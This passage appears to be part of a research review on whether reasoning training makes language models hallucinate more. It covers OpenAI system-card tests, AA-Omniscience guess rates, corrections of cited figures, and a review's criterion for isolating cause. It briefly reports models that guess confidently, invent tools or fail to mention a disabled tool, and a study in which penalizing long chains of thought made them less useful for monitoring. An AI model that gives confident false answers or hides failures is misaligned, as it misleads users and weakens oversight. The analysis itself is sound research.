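GPT-5.1 hallucinated slightly more than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than both. In August, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of answers for GPT-5's reasoning model. In the later system card, one of that model's rates is far lower and the other is higher, which is very unlikely if OpenAI gave the same model the same test. The results in the two cards therefore can't be combined into one series.

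The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports only one test. OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer instead. It then checks whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the clearest gains at low reasoning settings.

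OpenAI warns that these conversations are much harder than average, so the error rates don't describe normal use. The selection may also make new models look better by comparison, because every conversation was chosen for an earlier model's mistake. A new model with the same overall error rate would make some of its mistakes in other conversations. SimpleQA has the same weakness, because its questions were chosen for GPT-4's mistakes.

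Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said that the Astra card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly. It also noted a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement that each score is the highest achieved at any effort level. This matters especially for hallucination because the effort setting can change how often a model guesses.

Two October documents from OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list the same single hallucination test. Their hallucination sections don't include SimpleQA or PersonQA, so readers can't tell from them whether a GPT-6 model would have a lower hallucination rate on PersonQA than o1's 16%. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) adds that a model with a lower headline rate can still be unreliable on some kinds of factual question.

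### AA-Omniscience

The best continuous record comes from Artificial Analysis, which is not a model developer and has run its AA-Omniscience test on nearly every major model since November 2025. A language model wrote the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. According to The Decoder, the company keeps 90% of the questions private to stop developers from training on them. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on the public and private questions, so training on the public questions does not seem to have raised scores much.

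What the company calls the hallucination rate is the guess rate. From the accuracy and net score (right minus wrong) that it also publishes, a reader can recover the other figures:

wrong-answer rate = accuracy − net score

guess rate = (accuracy − net score) ÷ (100 − accuracy)

In April 2026, for example, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so it got 37% of the questions wrong. Its guess rate was 37 ÷ 43, or 86%.

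In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models' net scores fell as a result. Removing a question that a model had answered correctly lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its guess rate, which is calculated only from questions the model didn't answer correctly. So guess rates should be somewhat easier to compare across the two versions than accuracy, though still only roughly.

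### A wide spread among reasoning models

All the models below are reasoning models. The figures are percentages, and many are calculated from published figures, so they could be off by a point or two. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are less precise because they rely on Astra's net score at the next lower effort level.

| Model and effort | Version | Right | Wrong | Guess rate | Error rate among attempts |
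|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high | 1 | 39 | 49 | 81 | 56 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39 | 39 | 64 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 1 | 56 | 40 | 91 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55 | 22 | 49 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 1 | 57 | 37 | 86 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 1 | 58 | 39 | 92 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 1 | 62 | 19 | 51 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 69 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 1.1 | 65 | 17 | 50 | 21 |
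| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 1.1 | 66 or more | 20 or less | 59 | 24 or less |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 1.1 | under 49 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 4 or more |

Artificial Analysis's reports on Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra give no accuracy figure for either model, but their rankings narrow the possible range. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, which should put it at or above Opus 5.5's best result of 66%. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a guess rate of 55%. Gemini 4 Argon's net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46. Since it gave so few wrong answers, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

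Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many questions correctly as its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, but gave little more than half as many wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI also gave its two models a task that needed a search tool and disabled the tool. Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra.

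These improvements happened between one reasoning model and the next, so reasoning training does not inevitably produce a high guess rate. But progress has not been steady. At the highest effort settings, the guess rate of OpenAI's models rose from 80% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rise came in the year after OpenAI's own researchers had argued against rewarding guesses. The rate then dropped to 51%, and was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the revised test.

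Wrong answers as a share of all questions fell much more. GPT-5 got about half of the original test wrong, and GPT-6.2 Astra at most a fifth of the revised test. Much of that drop came from correct answers to more questions. A guess rate hides this progress because a question that a model used to guess wrong and now answers correctly drops out of both the numerator and the denominator.

The choice of rate also affects how the newest models compare. Fable 5.1 looks six times worse than Gemini 4 Carbon by guess rate, but it also answered 9 more questions in every hundred correctly. Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.1 only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point.

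When the test launched, Artificial Analysis found that larger models were more accurate but generally had neither higher nor lower guess rates than smaller ones, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead at the time to its models' low guess rates, and the strong positions of OpenAI and xAI to their models' accuracy.

### Figures that need correcting

*Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June blog post by Oliver Shrimpton on arrowtsx.dev, cites widely differing guess rates from AA-Omniscience: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The post doesn't give the models' accuracy on the test.

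The 86% matches Artificial Analysis' own figures, as the calculation above shows, but the 48% for Fable 5 doesn't match the figures Artificial Analysis published later. In September, *AA-Omniscience* reported 65% accuracy for that model at maximum effort. A guess rate of 48% would have given it a net score of about 48, but the highest score on the list was 44. Its guess rate at that setting must therefore have been about 60% or more, so the 48% probably belongs to a lower effort setting or an earlier run. The figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 come from Shrimpton's reading of the chart.

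Shrimpton's headline comparison is that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2. That is true of the guess rate, but it would be true of wrong answers as a share of all questions only if the two models were equally accurate. If GLM-5.2 got 30% of the questions right, it would have got about 20% wrong, a little over half of GPT-5.5's 37%.

He attributes the difference to model size and to training on too many facts. He also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 a programming request that couldn't work as written. DeepSeek V4 Pro used nearly ten times as many reasoning tokens and confidently produced a faulty program, while GLM-5.2 pointed out the contradiction after 12 seconds. The longer reasoning didn't help, but this was only one prompt. The blog post also lists large Claude models with much lower rates than GPT-5.5, which weakens the explanation based on size.

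Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is also in dispute. Artificial Analysis listed it at 11%, while Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported 4.2%, citing an update of November 7. Both figures are for version 1.1 of the test, so the test's revision can't explain the difference.

Two mix-ups could explain the 4.2% figure. Carbon's net score of 54 and guess rate of 11% imply that it got between 4% and 5% of all the questions wrong, so 4.2% may be roughly its wrong-answer rate, mislabeled. The article makes a similar mistake elsewhere, describing a 22% guess rate for one of xAI's Grok models as a share of all questions. Or the figure may belong to Gemini 4 Argon, whose guess rate was 4%. Until Artificial Analysis publishes a different figure, 11% is the guess rate to use for Carbon.

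### Models listed with and without reasoning

Artificial Analysis lists some models both with and without reasoning. These pairs are the most direct evidence on its leaderboard, but few leading models have them. Claude 4.5 Haiku is the clearest case. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis gave it a guess rate of 25% without reasoning. Only two entries were lower, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.1 Opus with reasoning, both at 0%.

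Those zeros are almost certainly missing data. A model that gave no wrong answers would have a net score equal to its accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus had a net score of 4.8 in November 2025, and *AA-Omniscience* grouped it with the models that knew the most, so it can't have got only 4.8% of the questions right.

If the zeros on the March list are errors, no reasoning model on it guessed less often than Haiku did with reasoning off. The test's launch paper gave Haiku a guess rate of 26% but didn't say whether reasoning was on. So Haiku's caution doesn't come from reasoning, and turning reasoning on doesn't seem to have lowered its guess rate further.

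GPT-5's results, by contrast, hint that a model can guess too often with or without much thinking. The launch paper placed GPT-5 at its minimal setting, which leaves out nearly all the thinking, among models with broad knowledge that guess too often. At high effort, its guess rate was still 81%.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking covers a wider gap, but as in the Haiku result, the two models had nearly the same guess rate (87% and 89% on SimpleQA). The reasoning model gave fewer wrong answers because it had learned, or could recall, more of the right ones.

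### Why so few non-reasoning models are left

In early 2025, a researcher could compare o1 with GPT-4o, or R1 with V3, and each was among its developer's best models. By late 2026, the leading models had all received reasoning training, because it brings large gains in mathematics, programming and tool use. Developers once sold separate chat and reasoning models, but now they usually sell one model with an effort setting. Anthropic also offers what Artificial Analysis labels "adaptive reasoning", in which the model adjusts how much it thinks.

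The models without reasoning that remain on the leaderboard are mostly old, small or both. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was among the models that knew less but seldom guessed. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest guess rate, 1%. A model that small knows few of the answers, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question. Fable 5.1's guess rate on the same version of the test was 73%, but the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the two models differ in almost every other way too.

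Some reasoning models have low hallucination rates. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 17% for a version of Grok 4.20 with reasoning. Gemini 4 Carbon later had a rate of 11% and an accuracy of about 59%. A reasoning model can therefore answer many questions correctly and decline to answer most of the rest.

Carbon's 11% could have come about in two ways, so it doesn't show how the model would have behaved without reasoning training. Google may have started from a cautious model that reasoning training left unchanged. It may equally have had to undo a large increase in hallucination with extra training in saying "I don't know", as Shi and colleagues did with their mathematics models.

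Some entries cover more than one model. Artificial Analysis tests Claude Fable with a "fallback", another model that can answer in its place. For Fable 5 the fallback was Opus 4.8, which guesses less according to Shrimpton's figures. The published rate combines the two models' answers in unknown proportions.

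## Whether any study isolates reasoning as the cause

Factors other than reasoning can make two models differ in hallucination rate. R1 made more unsupported claims than V3 in long answers, but DeepSeek also trained the two models on different examples and with different rewards. Knowing that the difference exists is enough for a user choosing between them, but a developer needs to know its cause to predict whether reasoning training will make the next model less truthful.

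Yu and colleagues looked for evidence of the cause in their October 2026 review, which covers 312 papers and company reports available by August 30. They picked out 34 that bear on whether better reasoning makes a model less reliable and found another 24 through further searches. None of these 58 met the one criterion they were checked against.

### The criterion

The criterion applies to one specified change, such as an extra stage of training or turning thinking on. Let Δ*R* be the resulting change in a score for reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in a score for factual reliability, with higher scores better on both. The change meets the criterion, and so counts as evidence of a trade-off, if

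Δ*R* > δ*R* and Δ*F* < −δ*F*

Here δ*R* is the smallest gain in reasoning that would matter, and δ*F* is the smallest loss of reliability that would matter. Researchers must set both margins before they see the results, so they can't choose margins that fit them. The whole range of statistical uncertainty, not just the best estimates, has to clear the margins.

To isolate reasoning as the cause, a study must compare two sides that differ only in reasoning. If the study changes reasoning when the model answers, both sides must use the same parameters and other settings. If it changes reasoning through training, both sides must start from the same model and share all other training choices. In either case, both sides must answer the same questions and have the same judge.

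In an invented example, a team gives two copies of a model the same training, then gives one copy an extra round of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The team has set δ*R* at 3 points and δ*F* at 2. The table shows four possible results, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

| Change in mathematics score | Change in share of claims that are true | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| +12 (9 to 15) | −7 (−10 to −4) | Yes |
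| +12 (9 to 15) | −4 (−7 to −1) | No, because the real loss could be only 1 point |
| +1 (−2 to 4) | −7 (−10 to −4) | No, because reasoning may not have improved |
| +12 (9 to 15) | −7 (−10 to −4), but the extra round also included new writing examples | No, because the new examples could explain the loss |

### Why no study met it

The review explains its verdict for eight representative studies. Six of them already appeared in the comparisons of released models, thinking modes and training runs.

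| Study | Result | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Models with both training stages recalled more facts, and most others recalled fewer | Data, rewards and optimization method vary together, and the study has no separate measure of reasoning |
| Chen and colleagues | R1 and QwQ-32B made more unsupported claims in long answers | The models have different parameters and give different amounts of detail |
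| Gekhman and colleagues | Thinking improved recall, but chains of thought with a false fact led to fewer right answers | The false facts arose naturally, so something else could explain the wrong answers |
| Kaishen Wang and colleagues | Thinking corrected more answers than it spoiled | Prompts and sampling settings differ between modes, and the study has no separate measure of reasoning |
| Zhao, Hooi and Ng | Longer thinking seldom raised accuracy and often led to more wrong answers | The number of tokens doesn't measure reasoning ability, and willingness to answer changed too |
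| Li and Ng | Their FSPO training improved both mathematics and truthfulness | Training for reasoning and training for factuality vary together |

The other two studies measured different things. One found that penalizing long chains of thought makes them less useful for monitoring a model. The other found that correcting an error in the chain of thought doesn't always correct the final answer.

This finding is about how researchers designed and reported their studies, and it does not show that the effect is absent. A study that never measured reasoning ability would fail the criterion even if reasoning training did make models less truthful. Yu and colleagues write that a study that fails it leaves the question unresolved.

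Not all 58 sources were attempts to demonstrate harm. The main results of Kaishen Wang's study and Li and Ng's study go in the opposite direction, so better controls wouldn't have made them evidence of a trade-off.

No source passed even when Yu and colleagues dropped the requirements for margins and uncertainty ranges, so these statistical rules don't explain the result. But their search could have missed a source that would pass. They describe the collection as curated rather than exhaustive, and used titles to decide which of the extra papers to examine first.

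### The training runs on tools and refusals

The controlled training runs are the strongest candidates for isolating reasoning as the cause, because researchers knew exactly what had changed. The review cites the runs on missing tools and on refusals to support the idea that rewards favor answering, but neither is among the eight studies in its table. Its main text doesn't explain why they fall short, though their designs suggest some reasons.

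Yin and colleagues came closest to isolating reasoning as the cause. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to call tools, using the same data, reward, optimization method and settings, but required only one copy to write out its thinking before acting. That copy scored 0.45 on the tool tasks, compared with 0.28 for the other, but was more than twice as likely to hallucinate when the tool it needed didn't exist. Both differences are in the direction the criterion requires, and the difference in hallucination is far too large to be explained by the choice of test requests.

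But the 0.45 measures tool use, not reasoning in general. The hallucination rate covers only requests that need a missing tool, so it doesn't show whether the model would also get more facts wrong in a biography. The study also gives one figure for each kind of training, without indicating how much the figures would vary if the training were repeated.

The copy that wrote out its thinking also learned the task much better, gaining 0.23 over the starting model's score of 0.22, while the other copy gained only 0.06. It may have invented tools more often because it was more practiced at tool use, and the thinking may have mattered only because it helped the model learn. Comparing the two copies at the same task score would help show whether thinking had an effect beyond helping the model learn. This should be possible because Yin and colleagues saved versions of the thinking model every 100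 steps.

They did test whether the training had simply made the model worse at following instructions. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4, so a general decline is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

Yin and colleagues also turned thinking on and off in two Qwen3 models, which keeps the parameters the same. Hallucination rates were higher with thinking on in all four comparisons, but three of the increases were between 1 and 4 points, small enough to be due to chance. The fourth, from 36.2% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B, came from the task with an irrelevant tool, where a model can fail without saying anything false.

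The refusal experiments by Shi and colleagues show that mathematics training made four models less likely to respond that a question had no answer. Their results table gives mathematics scores only after training, so it doesn't show exactly how much reasoning improved. Refusal is also only one part of factual reliability.

These runs also show a weakness in the criterion. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher on school mathematics when trained without unanswerable problems than when trained with some, but it also refused far fewer unanswerable word problems. If refusals count as factual reliability, leaving unanswerable problems out of training improved reasoning and reduced reliability, with nearly everything else the same.

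The unanswerable problems taught the other version to say "I don't know", which probably also led it to give fewer right answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that better reasoning made the ordinary version less truthful. A study can meet the criterion by showing that one change affected both scores, without showing that reasoning is the cause.

### Whether the bar is too high

Someone choosing between two released models doesn't need a study that isolates reasoning as the cause. A user who wants biographies from R1 or V3 is affected by everything about the model, including its training data and writing style, so Chen and colleagues' comparison is useful to that user whatever caused the difference.

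The same is true of switching a model's thinking on or off. Yu and colleagues object that prompts and sampling settings differ between Qwen3's two modes, but a user who follows Alibaba's advice changes those settings along with the mode. The prompts can't be made identical, because a change to the prompt turns thinking off.

However, a difference between two products is a poor guide to other products. The hallucination rate Vectara measured for R1 fell by nearly half after one update, even though the updated model still reasoned at length. Predicting how reasoning training will affect a new model requires evidence about the effect of the training itself, so most of the criterion's conditions are reasonable for this purpose. Published comparisons do include models that differ in data, rewards and starting model, and any of these differences could change a hallucination rate.

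Some of the conditions could be looser. R1 is already known to be better than V3 at mathematics, so a study of their hallucinations hardly needs to test that again. The statistical rule is also stricter than a single comparison requires. Yu and colleagues ask for a wider range that covers both changes at once, but if researchers test each change at the 5% level and require both to succeed, the chance of a false pass is already no more than 5%.

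In another respect, the criterion is too loose, because its formula doesn't specify how to measure factual reliability. When Wei, Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model with a right-or-wrong reward, it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, while its error rate on the questions it attempted barely changed. Reliability therefore rose, fell or stayed about the same depending on which rate is used, so two teams could apply the criterion to these results and reach opposite conclusions. Yu and colleagues partly recognize the problem, listing models' willingness to answer among the main reasons studies in this area seem to disagree.

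DeepSeek's tests during R1's development aren't in the review's table, but they are a useful check on a large model. Reinforcement learning applied directly to V3-Base raised both its mathematics score and its SimpleQA accuracy. If reliability is measured by accuracy, the only rate DeepSeek published, it improved along with mathematics.

A study that meets the criterion is practical for small models. Shi and colleagues needed about 150 GPU-hours on A100 chips to train a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training two versions five times each would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, which many university groups could afford. Only the developer of a leading commercial model could run such a study on it.

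Yu and colleagues outline an experiment of this kind to test whether rewards encourage guessing. Researchers would train copies of one model with randomly assigned rewards, keep the data and the amount of computing fixed, and repeat each run several times. They would then count hallucinations, useful answers and needless refusals on the same questions. Wei, Yang and colleagues did part of this by varying the reward, but they trained on factual questions, so they didn't test whether improving reasoning reduces reliability.

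### Two earlier surveys

Two earlier surveys described the link between reasoning and hallucination with more confidence. The first, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, September 2025), covers papers published through June 2025. It concluded that reasoning models do better on complex tasks, but that on simpler ones they "can also produce more significant hallucinations" than non-reasoning models.

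This conclusion rests partly on a misreading. Wang and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues, along with Li and Ng, as consistently finding higher hallucination rates in reasoning models. But in Yao and colleagues' tests, all four models with both training stages were more accurate than their counterparts. Wang and colleagues describe that result correctly in their next paragraph, on causes.

The second survey, by Hu and colleagues in January 2026, is more careful. They wrote of "growing evidence" for the link, but noted the debate about models that went through both training stages.

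Hu and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning systematically makes models less likely to abstain, and they cite two studies. The refusal runs by Shi and colleagues support the claim for small models trained on mathematics. The other study, by Zhao, Hooi and Ng, doesn't test it, because they varied how long already trained models reason and didn't train any.

The three surveys cover some of the same studies but apply different standards. The two earlier ones mostly examine whether reasoning models have had higher hallucination rates, and several comparisons published in 2025 found that they had. Yu and colleagues ask whether a gain in reasoning came with a loss of reliability when nothing else changed. They reach a more cautious conclusion mainly because this question is stricter, and their conclusion is compatible with R1 having hallucinated more than V3 in long answers.
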